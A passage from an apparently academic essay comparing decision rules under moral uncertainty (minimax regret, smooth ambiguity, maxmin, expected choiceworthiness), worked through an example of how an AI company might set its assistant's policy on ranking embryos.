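The main objection to minimax regret is that adding an option that is not chosen can still change the choice between the others. Suppose someone on the design team proposes a fourth policy, "Dissuade", under which the assistant declines to rank the embryos and presses the couple not to select one. It scores −20 on the permissive view, where it counts as bullying, and 12 on the restrictive view, and nobody on the team wants to adopt it.

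| Option | Regret on the permissive view | Regret on the restrictive view | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 0 | 22 | 22 |
| Qualified help | 6 | 13 | 13 |
| Decline | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Dissuade | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Minimax regret across the two views now chooses Decline instead of Qualified help. The best score on the restrictive view has risen from 2 to 12, which adds 10 to every earlier option's regret on that view. Decline's largest regret stays at 10, which was already its regret on the permissive view, while Qualified help's rises from 6 to 13. Yet Qualified help has a higher expected score than Decline at every credence in the designer's range.

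Halpern and Leung give an example with the same structure, in which a delivery robot has fallen downstairs with a load of cupcakes. The robot can continue, go back for a new load, or stop and check the damage. Under minimax regret, it should check. If it also has a fourth option, with twice the possible gain and twice the possible loss of continuing, it should continue instead.

This leaves the rule open to manipulation. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is strictly the best in some scenario, somebody can always make it the minimax regret choice by adding a suitable new option. Supporters of selection, like its opponents, could pull the policy towards their own position by proposing something more extreme. For example, they could propose that the assistant rank the embryos on every trait and argue for the top one. If this scored 25 on the permissive view and −40 on the restrictive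 one, the rule would switch from Qualified help to Help.

A better formula for combining regrets would not solve the problem. Anderson and Zachary prove that, with at least three options, any continuous rule based on regrets either depends on the menu in this way or is equivalent to minimising expected cost for some set of probabilities. They also construct a case in which minimax regret, applied to three options two at a time, ranks the second above the first, the third above the second, and the first above the third.

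The version that uses the credence range is less exposed to this problem. Dissuade has a lower expected score than some other option at every credence from 0.1 to 0.5, so adding it leaves the other options' regrets unchanged and the rule still chooses Help. But if Dissuade scored 30 on the restrictive view, it would be the best option at a credence of 0.5. Help's largest regret would then rise to 5 while Qualified help's stayed at 4.5, and the choice would change. Maxmin never has this problem, as *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) points out, and neither does MEC, because both rules value each option only by its own scores.

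### Whether the menu should matter

A defender of minimax regret can reply that how good an act is may depend on what else the agent could have done. In Szabo and Modgil's tunnel example, crashing the car into the wall seems like more than morality requires once the car can scrape along it instead.

This is a good reason to let a moral view's scores change when the menu changes, but it does not justify what happens in the embryo example, where the scores of the first three options stay the same. The permissive view still favours Qualified help over Decline by 4 points, and the restrictive view still favours Decline by 3. The larger menu gives no new reason, on either view, to change the ranking of these two policies or the strength of the preference between them. The restrictive view's regret is now higher, which a defender could point to, but it is 10 points higher under both policies.

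As a practical remedy, the designer could fix the menu in advance by listing every policy that the company is able and willing to adopt, publishing the list before anyone scores it, and refusing later additions unless the company would seriously consider using them. The designer could also remove each rejected option in turn and report whether the choice changes. These steps would prevent most deliberate manipulation, but two companies with the same moral opinions could still choose different policies because they began with different lists. An assistant that can reply in almost any words has no natural list of options.

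Anderson and Zachary suggest measuring each option against the median score instead of the best one, because one extreme option barely moves the median. With Dissuade on the list, this rule still chooses Qualified help, which is at most 1.5 points below the median on either view, compared with 2 for Decline. But if somebody proposes two almost identical versions of Dissuade, the medians move further and the rule chooses Decline, so the designer would still need to control which options are listed.

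### Stoye's axioms

The economist Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, views menu dependence more favourably, treating it as a sign of ambiguity. On this view, if adding irrelevant options can change what people choose, they are behaving as if they don't know the probabilities. The axioms set out which conditions a chooser must accept to follow minimax regret and which they must give up.

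Several of the conditions, including uncertainty aversion, resemble those behind maxmin. The version without probabilities also has a symmetry condition, which Gulko and Leung (2015) explain in *Maximin Safety* as the idea that no state counts as more or less likely than another. A designer who finds one moral view much more plausible than its rivals has good reason to reject that condition and should use the credence range instead.

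Minimax regret and maxmin satisfy different independence conditions. If the chooser mixes every option on the menu with the same further option, in the same proportion, the choice under minimax regret stays the same. Under maxmin, it is guaranteed to stay the same only when the further option's value does not vary across states. But maxmin ranks any two options the same way whatever else is on the menu, while minimax regret guarantees this only for options whose value does not vary across states.

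Minimax regret also satisfies a weaker condition about the menu. Adding an option cannot change the choice among the existing ones unless the new option is strictly the best in at least one state. If Dissuade had scored 1 on the restrictive view instead of 12, adding it would not have changed the choice among the other options. The rule is therefore immune to some added options that sway people, such as the unattractive pen in an experiment that Gulko and Leung describe. In that experiment, 36 per cent of participants chose a Cross pen over $6 in cash. When the researchers offered another group the unattractive pen as well, 46 per cent chose the Cross pen, although only 2 per cent wanted the unattractive one.

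Stoye's axioms, like Gilboa and Schmeidler's, refer to options with the same value in every state. Applying Stoye's justification for minimax regret to moral views therefore requires comparing levels of value across those views, although the rule itself can work without such comparisons.

### Regret and unlikely views

Minimax regret across views ignores credences, so an unlikely view can still determine the choice. Suppose the designer adds a view on which any ranking of embryos is complicity in killing, and on which Help and Qualified help each score −1,000 and Decline scores 0. The largest regret is now 1,000 for Help and Qualified help and 10 for Decline, so the rule chooses Decline even if almost nobody finds the new view credible.

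Britain's electricity planning shows this happening in practice. Each year the system operator, National Grid ESO, recommended how much generating capacity to secure for a future winter, weighing the cost of power stations against the risk of blackouts. Its 2015 report used minimax regret with 19 scenarios. Anderson and Zachary found that the two most extreme scenarios alone determined the recommendation of 47.8 gigawatts, and that changing the other 17 would have made no difference unless one of them became more extreme still. In 2021 a government-appointed expert panel expressed concern about how extreme the deciding scenarios were. Minimax regret doesn't use probabilities, so the planners avoided arguing about them, but they still had to argue about which scenarios to include.

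Using the credence range limits the problem, as it did for maxmin. For people who do not want to use probabilities at all, *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) proposes multiplying the regret in each state by a weight that reflects how fully the state belongs among the possibilities under consideration. If the permissive view has a weight of 1 and the restrictive view a weight of 0.4, the largest regret of Help in the original example falls from 12 to 4.8, and Help replaces Qualified help as the choice. The method can also give a weight to a residual state that stands for everything the planner failed to list, such as a moral view that nobody on the design team had thought of.

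Halpern and Leung attach similar weights to whole probability distributions and adjust them as evidence arrives. A designer has no comparable evidence about which moral view is correct, so the weights would have to come from judgement. Weighting also allows some fanaticism, because a view with a weight of 0.01 still produces a regret of 1,000 if its scores for two options differ by 100,000 points. The designer would have to defend both the weight and the stakes, much as under MEC.

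## Smooth ambiguity: setting the degree of caution

In the embryo example, maxmin and minimax regret depend only on the ends of the credence range, 0.1 and 0.5, even if the designer finds 0.3 far more plausible than either. The smooth ambiguity rule weights every credence the designer considers possible by its plausibility. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005) proposed the rule in economics, in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, for people who are unsure about the probabilities of facts, so using it for moral views is an extension.

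### Two layers of averaging

The designer first calculates an option's expected choiceworthiness at each possible credence, just as under MEC. The designer then applies a concave function φ, which penalises low values more than it rewards high ones, and averages the results:

V(A) = w₁ × φ(EC₁(A)) + w₂ × φ(EC₂(A)) + … + wₘ × φ(ECₘ(A))

EC₁(A) is the expected choiceworthiness of option A at the first credence. The second-order weight w₁ is the designer's confidence that the first credence is right, and the weights add up to 1. In the economists' version, the inner average is over possible states of the world, and the scores are utilities.

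A common choice for the function is φ(x) = −exp(−*a* × x), where a larger *a* means more caution. With *a* = 0.35, expected scores of 8, 4 and 0 become about −0.06, −0.25 and −1. Falling from 4 to 0 therefore lowers φ about four times as much as falling from 8 to 4.

Suppose the designer gives equal weight to credences of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 in the restrictive view. The expected scores at these credences are, respectively, 8, 4 and 0 for Help; 3.5, 2.5 and 1.5 for Qualified help; and 0.2, 0.6 and 1 for Decline. The table gives each option's equivalent sure score, which is the score that would be just as good if the option had it at every credence.

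| Value of *a* | Help | Qualified help | Decline | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.6 | Help |
| 0.1 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.6 | Help |
| 0.35 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.6 | Help or Qualified help |
| 1 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 0.5 | Qualified help |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.3 | Qualified help |
| Very large | 0 | 1.5 | 0.2 | Qualified help |

Help wins when *a* is below about 0.35, and Qualified help wins above that. Decline never wins, because Qualified help has a higher expected score at all three credences.

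The first and last rows are rules from earlier sections. When *a* is close to 0, the function is almost a straight line and the rule becomes MEC at the average credence, 0.3. When *a* is very large, only each option's lowest expected score matters. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002) prove in a draft of their paper that the rule approaches maxmin over the credences that have some weight, however small. If the designer gave even 1 per cent of the weight to a credence of 0.9, a large enough *a* would lead to Decline, because at that credence Help scores −8 and Qualified help −0.5.

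### Separating ignorance from caution

Klibanoff and colleagues mainly object to maxmin because its range mixes evidence with caution. Using the range to represent only the evidence fixes the degree of caution at its maximum. The smooth rule separates the two, using the weights to represent what the designer knows and *a* to represent how much the remaining uncertainty should matter.

Suppose further study persuades the designer to change the weights from one third each to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The result under MEC stays the same because the average credence is still 0.3, and the result under maxmin stays the same because the ends of the range haven't moved. Under the smooth rule, however, *a* must now exceed about 0.55, instead of 0.35, for Qualified help to win. Because the smooth rule sets the weights and the degree of caution separately, a critic can accept one and dispute the other.

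The smooth rule also avoids abrupt changes in what counts as an improvement. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes this problem for AI training in which an adversary chooses how much weight each set of preferences receives. An unrestricted adversary puts all the weight on the preferences that the system currently serves worst, so only improvements on those preferences count, and the objective has a kink wherever a different set becomes the worst. The paper restricts the adversary to a smaller family of distributions, which can still leave some kinks. Under the smooth rule, an improvement at any credence with positive weight raises an option's value.

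### What the weights and scores have to mean

A second-order weight is confidence that a credence is right, so there must be some standard for what makes a credence right. Klibanoff and colleagues give the example of a manager who asks several experts how likely a venture is to succeed. The experts report different probabilities, and the manager has some opinion about how credible each expert is. A weight can then be the manager's confidence that a particular expert is the best informed. A designer could treat a panel of ethicists in the same way, but no later event would reveal which of them had judged the moral question best.

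The original argument for the rule relies on bets about which probability is right. It assumes that a person maximises expected utility both when betting at known odds and when betting on which probability is right. The person then values an ordinary bet by working out what it would be worth at each probability. φ is concave if the person is more averse to risk when betting on which probability is right than when betting at known odds. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) derives the rule from preferences over ordinary bets alone. It also studies a special case in which the decision-maker believes that data could reveal the true probabilities. That condition suits the compromise reading of credences, but not the epistemic one.

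Like maxmin over the range, the smooth rule depends on level comparisons between moral views. If the designer adds 10 points to every score on the restrictive view, Help wins at every value of *a*.

With an exponential function, adding the same number to all scores on all views leaves the ranking unchanged, so the designer does not have to say where zero lies on the common scale. Klibanoff and colleagues prove that only exponential and linear functions have this property, which they call a constant ambiguity attitude.

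People may not behave this way. In an experiment, Berger and Bosetti (2020, *Characterizing ambiguity attitudes using model uncertainty*) found that aversion to ambiguity declines as the expected values rise. Baillon and Placido (2019) note that most models assume constant aversion, while economic applications of the smooth rule often depend on decreasing aversion.

Decreasing aversion has its own drawback for a designer, because a benefit common to two policies could change the choice between them. Klibanoff and colleagues give an example with a logarithmic function, comparing a bet with a 0.18 chance of winning 1 to a bet whose chance is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. The rule ranks the first bet higher, but if both bets also pay 100 on an unrelated event with a probability of one half, it ranks the second higher. A logarithm also requires positive numbers, so scores that run from −10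 to 10, such as Help's, would need an arbitrary shift. The exponential form is therefore probably the better choice for moral scores, even if it describes people less well.

The smooth rule has a serious weakness, though, in its extreme fanaticism. Suppose the designer adds a view on which any ranking of embryos scores −10,000 and declining scores 0. The designer is almost certain that this view deserves no credence, but gives a weight of one in a trillion to the possibility that it deserves a credence of 0.01. Under MEC, this lowers Help's score by about a ten-billionth of a point. Under the smooth rule with *a* at 0.35, it makes Decline the choice, because φ turns an expected score of about −100 into a penalty of roughly a quadrillion. A gentler concave function would reduce the effect but could not rule out fanaticism, since every such function falls at least as fast as some straight line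 as scores get worse. The designer would have to limit the scores or leave such views out.

### Averaging the weights into one credence

A defender of MEC can object that a designer who can state second-order weights no longer faces ambiguity. With equal weights, credences of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 average to 0.3, where MEC chooses Help. If the designer could not defend a credence of 0.3, it is unclear how they could defend three weights of one third.

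Klibanoff and colleagues would accept the arithmetic but deny that it settles the choice. A guess that a particular expert has a 20 per cent chance of being the best informed rests on less information than a lottery's known 20 per cent chance, so a person may reasonably be more cautious about the guess, as with Ellsberg's two urns.

Some experiments test whether this caution is just a failure to combine probabilities. Berger and Bosetti, in *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, questioned 80 people at the Paris climate conference in 2015, more than half of them climate negotiators. Each participant compared an urn holding 50 red and 50 black balls with three others:

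| Urn | What the participant knew | Share who preferred the known 50–50 urn |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | all red or all black, depending on a fair coin | 30% |
| Two experts | one expert thought all the balls were red, the other that all were black | 51% |
| Unknown mix | 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions | 57.5% |

The two-expert urn is the closest to a designer's position. The coin-toss urn tests the arithmetic, because anyone who combines the probabilities correctly should be indifferent between it and the known urn. Of the 58 participants who were not indifferent between the known urn and the unknown mix, 24 were indifferent about the coin toss. In a sample of 189 university students, 102 of the 150 who were not indifferent about the unknown mix were indifferent about the coin toss. Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti found in *Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion* that more sophisticated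 participants are still averse to ambiguity, but that this aversion is no longer strongly linked to their attitudes to two-stage lotteries.

Many people who can average known probabilities therefore still treat unknown ones differently. This is evidence that their caution isn't an error in arithmetic, but it doesn't show that they are right. The objection is also harder to answer in the designer's case, because the smooth rule needs weights that are reliable enough to use but not reliable enough for simple averaging. If the weights came from the sampling error of a large survey, they would be ordinary probabilities, and the designer would have little reason to treat them with caution. If they are guesses, the rule's answer depends on them as well as on *a*. A designer could test several sets of weights, but would then need another rule for choosing when the sets favor different policies.

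### Epstein's urns and the authors' reply

The economist Epstein (2010) challenged the rule with two thought experiments in *A Paradox for the “Smooth Ambiguity” Model of Preference*. In one, an urn holds one red ball and two others, each blue or green. A draw from a second urn determines the colours of those two. The second urn holds one ball labelled *r* and two labelled *b* or *g* in unknown proportions. Drawing *r* gives the first urn one ball of each colour, drawing *b* makes both of the other balls blue, and drawing *g* makes them both green.

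People can bet on the colour from the first urn or on the label from the second. Both bets resemble Ellsberg's, so someone who prefers red to blue should also prefer *r* to *b*. But each label corresponds to a possible composition of the first urn, and the smooth model assumes that people maximise expected utility when they bet on which composition is right. As Epstein applies it, the model therefore allows people to be averse to ambiguity about the first urn but not the second, although they know less about the second.

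Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012), in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, replied that Epstein's description of the problem left too much out. They included both draws in the description of what might happen, so that the second-order weights apply to the possible contents of the second urn. The model then predicts aversion to ambiguity about both urns, with stronger aversion for the second.

Epstein had anticipated this move, objecting that if the second urn is only imagined, the modeller can always redescribe the problem to fit the person's choices, so no evidence could count against the assumption about second-order bets. Klibanoff and colleagues answered that experimenters can test the assumption with physical urns, and that a model need not be testable in every setting to be useful. This is a good defence of the model for urns, but a designer's second urn stands for whatever determines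 the right credence in a moral view, and nobody can draw from it to settle a bet.

The dispute also affects whether anyone can measure *a* in one setting and use it in another. Epstein gives the second urn 90 balls, 30 of them labelled *r*, and then tells the person that at least 20 are labelled *b* and at least 20 *g*. A bet on blue from the first urn should now seem less ambiguous and so more attractive. On Epstein's analysis, the person's beliefs about the first urn are unchanged, since *b* and *g* were already equally likely, so only a change in φ could explain the new preference. In that case φ is not a stable attitude across problems. In the authors' fuller description, the new information rules out the most lopsided mixes, so the weights change and φ can stay the same.

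The reply shows only that people who make such choices could have a stable *a*. It also means that anyone measuring *a* needs a full account of what respondents know, because differences in information may otherwise look like differences in attitude.

Epstein's other experiment uses two urns, each with an unknown mix of red and blue balls set independently of the other. Epstein thinks that a person averse to ambiguity would be indifferent between betting on red from the first urn, betting on red from the second, and tossing a coin to choose between those bets. Klibanoff and colleagues think such a person would prefer the coin toss, because it spreads the exposure over two separate unknowns, and they cite an experiment that found evidence for this. The smooth rule also ranks the coin toss higher. Maxmin gives it no extra value, because in the worst case both urns are unfavourable. On this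 point the smooth rule seems more sensible for a company with policies on many unrelated moral questions, because its guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the most damaging direction at once.

### Choosing a value for *a*

No theorem determines *a*. Its value depends on the units, so multiplying every score by 10 requires dividing *a* by 10 to keep the same degree of caution. A designer could estimate *a* by describing two equally believable advisers and asking stakeholders to compare two policies. The first policy scores 10 if one adviser's credence is right and 0 if the other's is. The second gets the same score either way. Stakeholders would say how high that sure score must be for the two policies to be equally good.

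| Sure score | Implied value of *a* |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 4 | about 0.08 |
| 3 | about 0.18 |
| 1.9 | about 0.35 |

Respondents would find it difficult to understand scores measured in points of choiceworthiness. Concrete outcomes are easier to imagine, but people's moral views about them may affect their answers. An organisation that opposes embryo selection might give very cautious answers because it expects caution to lead to refusals. Questions about an unrelated subject would reduce this problem, but only if people are equally cautious about both subjects.

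Researchers have measured *a* with bets for money. Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji (2018), in *The strength of sensitivity to ambiguity*, showed students at Tilburg University two bags, one with 7 orange and 3 blue balls and the other with 3 orange and 7 blue. A numbered ball drawn from a third bag determined which of the two the final ball would come from. The students could only peek briefly into the third bag, so they had only a rough idea of the odds. They then chose repeatedly between sure amounts of money and bets that paid €16 if the final ball was a given colour. From these choices the researchers estimated each student's second-order weight, attitude to risk and value of *a*.

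The median *a* among the 84 students analysed was 0.079. The typical student valued an ambiguous bet less than someone with the same beliefs and attitude to risk but no aversion to ambiguity would have, by about 7 per cent of the bet's expected value. For 31 students, assuming that both bags were equally likely instead of estimating the weights would have changed the estimated discount by at least 5 percentage points.

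The study shows that attitudes to ambiguity can be measured, but a designer can't simply adopt its median for an AI system. About half the students disliked ambiguity and roughly a quarter sought it out, so the designer would still have to decide whose attitude to use. The students were also betting for themselves, and whether a designer may be equally cautious on other people's behalf is a separate moral question. The median would also have to be converted to the scale of Help's scores. At the students' median attitude to risk, the €16 prize was worth about 14 units of utility. If the designer treats that as equivalent to the 20 points between Help's best and worst scores, the students' median becomes an *a* of about 0.06, and the rule chooses Help. But nothing justifies that equivalence, which is as arbitrary as matching the ranges of two moral views.

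Climate economists have already applied the rule to public policy. *Ambiguity and climate policy* uses it to study when more aversion to ambiguity would justify larger cuts in emissions. A later paper, *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions*, shows that more aversion does not always favour the policy that looks more cautious. Aversion to ambiguity about climate sensitivity and economic damage increases the recommended cuts, while aversion to ambiguity about the cost of making them reduces them. Similarly, a designer who is unsure how much refusals harm people may find that raising *a* makes the system more willing to help.

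Working backwards from the choice is easier. In the embryo example, Qualified help beats Help only if *a* is above 0.35. At 0.35, a designer would accept a sure score of as little as 1.9 in place of a policy equally likely to score 0 or 10. Stakeholders can say whether that much caution seems excessive without agreeing on an exact value for *a*. If most of them would insist on a sure score of at least 3, the designer can choose Help under these weights and scores.

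## Whether designers may be cautious at other people's expense

An investor who avoids a fund because its odds are unknown gives up only their own possible gains, but when a designer chooses a cautious moral policy, other people bear the loss. In the embryo example, moving from Help to Qualified help lowers expected choiceworthiness by 1.5 points at the best guess of 0.3, and couples who wanted the full ranking don't get it. A bolder policy can also harm people who had no say in it. If the restrictive view is correct, Help wrongs disabled people on a large scale. Either way, the designer is deciding for other people, so a personal preference for caution is not enough to justify the choice.

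### Unknown odds as a burden

*Egalitarianism under severe uncertainty* (Rowe and Voorhoeve 2018) begins with a decision the British government faced in spring 2009, when a new strain of swine flu was spreading and it had to choose how much medicine to buy. Enough antivirals and vaccine for everyone would be part of a £1.2 billion package, about 1 per cent of that year's health budget. A limited stock would cost much less.

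Rowe and Voorhoeve think a decision-maker should improve people's prospects, raise total well-being, and reduce inequality both in prospects and in how people's lives turn out. A decision-maker may also, but need not, in their view, count severe uncertainty as a burden that makes a person's prospects worse. Suppose Ann will go blind without treatment, and each of two treatments will either cure her or do nothing. One has a known 50 per cent chance of curing her. The other is new, and nobody knows its odds. A doctor averse to uncertainty gives Ann the treatment with known odds.

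A defender of allowing this can argue that rationality does not require the doctor to invent an exact probability when the evidence supports only a range. That range gives a range of expected values, and the defender holds that the doctor may give the lower values more weight than the higher ones, as alpha-maxmin does when α is above one half. The defender can add that more people dislike unknown odds than seek them out, so a moderately cautious doctor who cannot ask every patient will come fairly close to what patients want.

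This argument is about uncertain facts, and only part of it carries over to moral views. The three steps work equally well for a designer whose credence in a moral view lies between 0.1 and 0.5, but the idea of a burden on individuals does not carry over. Ann's prospects are uncertain because she may go blind, whereas philosophers' disagreement about embryos does not make a couple's future less certain. Egalitarianism is also a contested moral view, so a designer who defends caution on egalitarian grounds has already taken a side. And people's dislike of unknown odds in their own affairs does not show how cautious they want a company to be about moral mistakes.

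Caution can also conflict with equality. Suppose Ann and Bea are both going blind, and each would have a lifetime well-being of 50 if blind and 80 if cured. One treatment will cure exactly one of them, and nobody knows which. Another will cure both or neither, with unknown odds. Each woman's prospects are the same under both treatments. A doctor who puts a weight of 0.6 on the worst case values the second treatment at 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 80 = 62. The first treatment gives an average of 65. If the doctor also dislikes inequality, they might value this at 63, but they will still choose it over the second treatment. A doctor who disliked inequality just as much but was neutral about uncertainty would value the second treatment at 65 and choose it.

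Rowe and Voorhoeve permit either choice. A proposed amendment to their theory would require the doctor to ignore uncertainty aversion whenever it conflicts with avoiding inequality. The argument for this is that an optional attitude should not reduce the weight of something morally required. On their theory, inequality is objectionable whoever is deciding, while uncertainty is a burden only for decision-makers who are averse to it. With the numbers above, even a slight dislike of inequality would then favour the treatment that cures both or neither.

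As the amendment suggests, calling caution merely permissible is a poor answer to someone who says that the designer owed them help. But a designer could not apply the amendment directly, because it assumes that everyone knows what morality requires, and the moral views disagree about whether the couple are owed a ranking.

### Splitting a donation

*How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (Buchak 2023) gives a better model for a designer. Most of the uncertainty it discusses is about facts, such as whether a programme works, but it explicitly includes uncertainty about values. For example, a donor choosing between a charity that only lengthens lives and one that only improves them may not know which matters more.

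Suppose the donor has $200. Each $100 does 2 units of good if it goes to the charity whose benefit matters more and 1 unit otherwise. The donor's credence that length matters more lies between 0.25 and 0.75, and the rest goes to quality.

| Donation | Expected good at 0.25 | At 0.5 | At 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 to longer lives | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| $200 to better lives | 3.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| $100 to each | 3 | 3 | 3 |

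At a credence of 0.5 the three donations are equally good, so a donor with that best guess and no aversion to ambiguity has no reason to prefer any of them. An ambiguity-averse donor splits the money. Splitting protects the donor because a lower credence in one view means a higher credence in the other. It would give no protection if both charities' chances of success could be low at once. A designer's credences in rival moral views add up to 1, so a lower credence in one always means a higher credence in at least one other.

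In this example the hedge involves no expected loss for the recipients, so they can hardly complain. Qualified help does involve an expected loss on the designer's best guess, and Buchak's argument supports accepting such a loss only if somebody has already justified the degree of aversion.

Hedging also depends on what other people are doing. Buchak points out that if most donors already support one of two charities, an ambiguity-averse donor who cares about the total good may give everything to the other. By the same reasoning, if every rival assistant ranked embryos on every trait, a cautious designer might decline to rank them at all, to hedge on society's behalf, though that would be a strange reason to give the company's own users. Buchak leaves open whether to treat giving as an individual or a collective enterprise.

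Ambiguity aversion also differs from precaution. Buchak compares a programme that reliably does about 1 unit of good with one that makes a disaster less likely. If the disaster would do 100 units of harm and the second programme lowers its probability by 1 percentage point, the two have the same expected value. But if the reduction could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 points, the second programme's expected value could be as low as half a unit, so an ambiguity-averse donor prefers the reliable one. A risk-averse donor, who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes even when their probabilities are known, would favour the programme that makes the disaster less likely. An AI company that describes its policy as cautious should therefore say whether it is guarding against poorly known probabilities or against terrible outcomes.

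Buchak does not settle whether a donor should adopt their own attitude to ambiguity, that of the people the money is meant to help, or one that is objectively right for decisions affecting others. For an AI system, the company's own attitude seems the least suitable. The people affected have varying attitudes and may disagree about who counts as affected. An objectively right attitude would avoid both problems, but there is a serious argument that it would be neutrality toward ambiguity.

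### A proof that impartial judgement is neutral

Bradley, in *Impartial Evaluation Under Ambiguity*, sets three conditions for somebody judging what is best for a group:

- It does not matter which person has which level of well-being.
- If one policy's outcome is at least as good as another's in every possible state of the world, the first policy is at least as good overall. Bradley calls this State Dominance.
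- If two policies do not differ in equality, and one gives every person a better prospect, that policy is better overall.

Many people who disagree about ethics could accept all three. Yet together they rule out ambiguity aversion.

The proof uses two urns of ten balls, each ball black or white. One urn has five black balls and the other has an unknown number. Jocelyn and Kit each receive a bet that gives 1 unit of well-being for a win and 0 for a loss. Under the first policy, Jocelyn bets on black and Kit on white from the known urn. Under the second, they make the same bets on the unknown urn.

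| Ball from known urn | Ball from unknown urn | First policy: Jocelyn, Kit | Second policy: Jocelyn, Kit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Black | White | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| White | Black | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| White | White | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

If unknown odds make a person's prospect worse, the first policy is better for both Jocelyn and Kit, so by the third condition it is better overall. But whichever balls are drawn, each policy produces one winner and one loser. An impartial judge does not mind which of them wins, so the two policies are equally good in every row. By State Dominance they are then equally good overall, which contradicts the conclusion that the first is better.

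Bradley shows that under these conditions the same prospect must be equally good for everyone, so it does not help to suppose that only Jocelyn is averse to ambiguity. Bradley then extends the result to the judge's own attitude. For any unequal outcome, there is an equal one that the judge considers just as good. If the judge replaces every unequal outcome with its equal counterpart, everyone faces the same prospect. Unknown odds do not make that prospect worse for any individual, so they cannot make it worse for the group.

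Anyone who wants to allow ambiguity aversion has to reject one of the conditions. Maxmin and the smooth rule both rely on State Dominance, so their defenders would probably reject the third condition. They could say that the judge, unlike the individuals, sees that the individuals' bets cancel out and that the group is certain to have one winner. Rowe and Voorhoeve criticise a stronger version of the condition on this ground. Bradley replies that if unknown odds harm individuals, it is hard to see why the judge should ignore that harm when adding up what is good for everyone. One could instead deny that the judge can always rank two policies when the evidence is poor. That may be honest, but an AI system still needs a default policy.

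Bradley's result concerns people's well-being when the facts are uncertain. If moral views replace states of the world, State Dominance requires that an option at least as good as another on every view be at least as good overall. A designer should accept this condition, but the other two apply less widely. Some moral views give parents special reasons to favour their own child, so they are not impartial in Bradley's sense. The dispute about embryos also concerns rights, contempt and moral standing, and a policy can violate a right without making anyone's life go worse.

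The result therefore has the most force where moral views disagree about what makes a life go well, as in Buchak's choice between longer and better lives. Someone who accepts all of Bradley's conditions would have no ambiguity-based reason to split the money in that case.

### Two draws from the same urn

Jabarian (2019), in *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion*, objects that avoiding unknown odds can leave a patient worse off. A doctor must give Ann two doses in succession, choosing either of two medicines for each. One medicine has a known success rate of 50 per cent, and the other has never been tried on her illness. Jabarian represents the treatment by two draws from urns of red and black balls, replacing the first ball before the second draw. Ann recovers if the two colours match. The urn for the known medicine is half red, and the urn for the untested one has an unknown share *p*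 of red balls.

With two draws from the known urn, the chance of a match is one half. One draw from each urn also gives one half, whatever the value of *p*. Two draws from the unknown urn match if both are red or both are black, so the chance is *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

| Share of red balls in the unknown urn | Chance of a match with two draws from it |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 |
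| 1 | 1 |

The chance is never below one half, and the table would look the same with the colours reversed. Drawing twice from the unknown urn is therefore at least as good as any other plan, and better unless the urn happens to be evenly mixed. But a doctor who treats every draw from the unknown urn as morally bad will avoid it both times. Jabarian adds that this happens if the doctor chooses one draw at a time without thinking ahead, even though a better plan was available from the start.

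The example is a good objection to avoiding ambiguity step by step, but not to the four rules applied to whole plans. Maxmin values a plan by its lowest chance of success, which is one half for each plan here, so it doesn't rule out two draws from the unknown urn. MEC, minimax regret and the smooth rule all favour that plan unless the doctor is certain that the urn is evenly mixed. Rowe and Voorhoeve could give the same answer, because they too can judge the whole prospect. A designer facing moral ambiguity should likewise score policies together when they depend on the same disputed claim, since their uncertainties may offset each other.

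Jabarian also objects to a planner imposing caution on someone who does not want it. If Ann would accept the uncertain treatment in the hope of a better life, the planner has no good reason to overrule her. This objection is persuasive when Ann alone bears the risk, but less so in the embryo case, because the couple may be willing to risk a moral mistake that, on the restrictive view, would harm other people.

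### Reasons that people can assess

Some philosophers doubt that moral uncertainty should affect decisions. Van de Poel discusses Brian Hedden's argument that moral facts are accessible in principle, so ignorance of them is no excuse. If that were right, a designer who chose the wrong policy could not defend the choice by pointing to a careful procedure. Van de Poel replies that even a serious person may be unable to find the moral facts in practice. Others object that people who act on moral uncertainty care about "doing the right thing" in the abstract rather than about what makes the act right, such as the welfare of the people affected. Van de Poel does not think this justifies ignoring moral uncertainty, but shares the worry that a calculation can become disconnected from moral reasons.

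Van de Poel therefore requires that a decision imposing risks on others be "weakly justifiable". The decision-maker must be able to state the moral reasons for it and explain why they think it is right on balance, even if they are mistaken. In van de Poel's view, MEC fails this test because each option's total combines the strength of the moral reasons with the decision-maker's confidence in the theories that supply them, so the total doesn't show how the reasons themselves compared.

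A defender of MEC can argue on procedural grounds that people might accept the result of a fair calculation, just as they accept the result of an election without agreeing on the reasons for it. Van de Poel answers that democratic procedures have a legitimacy that MEC lacks, because MEC starts from one decision-maker's credences. The defender's argument is somewhat stronger if the credences represent public support, though the public would still have to accept the scores. The defender might also say that being right matters more than being able to explain oneself. Van de Poel doubts that MEC is more likely to be right, partly because it requires comparisons between moral theories, a problem that Nissan-Rozen and several other philosophers have raised.

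The objection seems too strong in simple cases. A designer who chose Help could say, "We think parents are probably entitled to this information, and the wrong we risk is not much greater than the good we expect to do." This explanation gives reasons and admits doubt, but it becomes much less convincing when there are a dozen views, or when one very unlikely view determines the result.

As the lockdown example showed, worst-view maximin at least lets a designer name the wrong that the policy avoids. People can assess a reason such as "We avoided what is gravely wrong according to a serious view", but the designer can give it honestly only after separately testing which views are credible and how bad the wrong would be.

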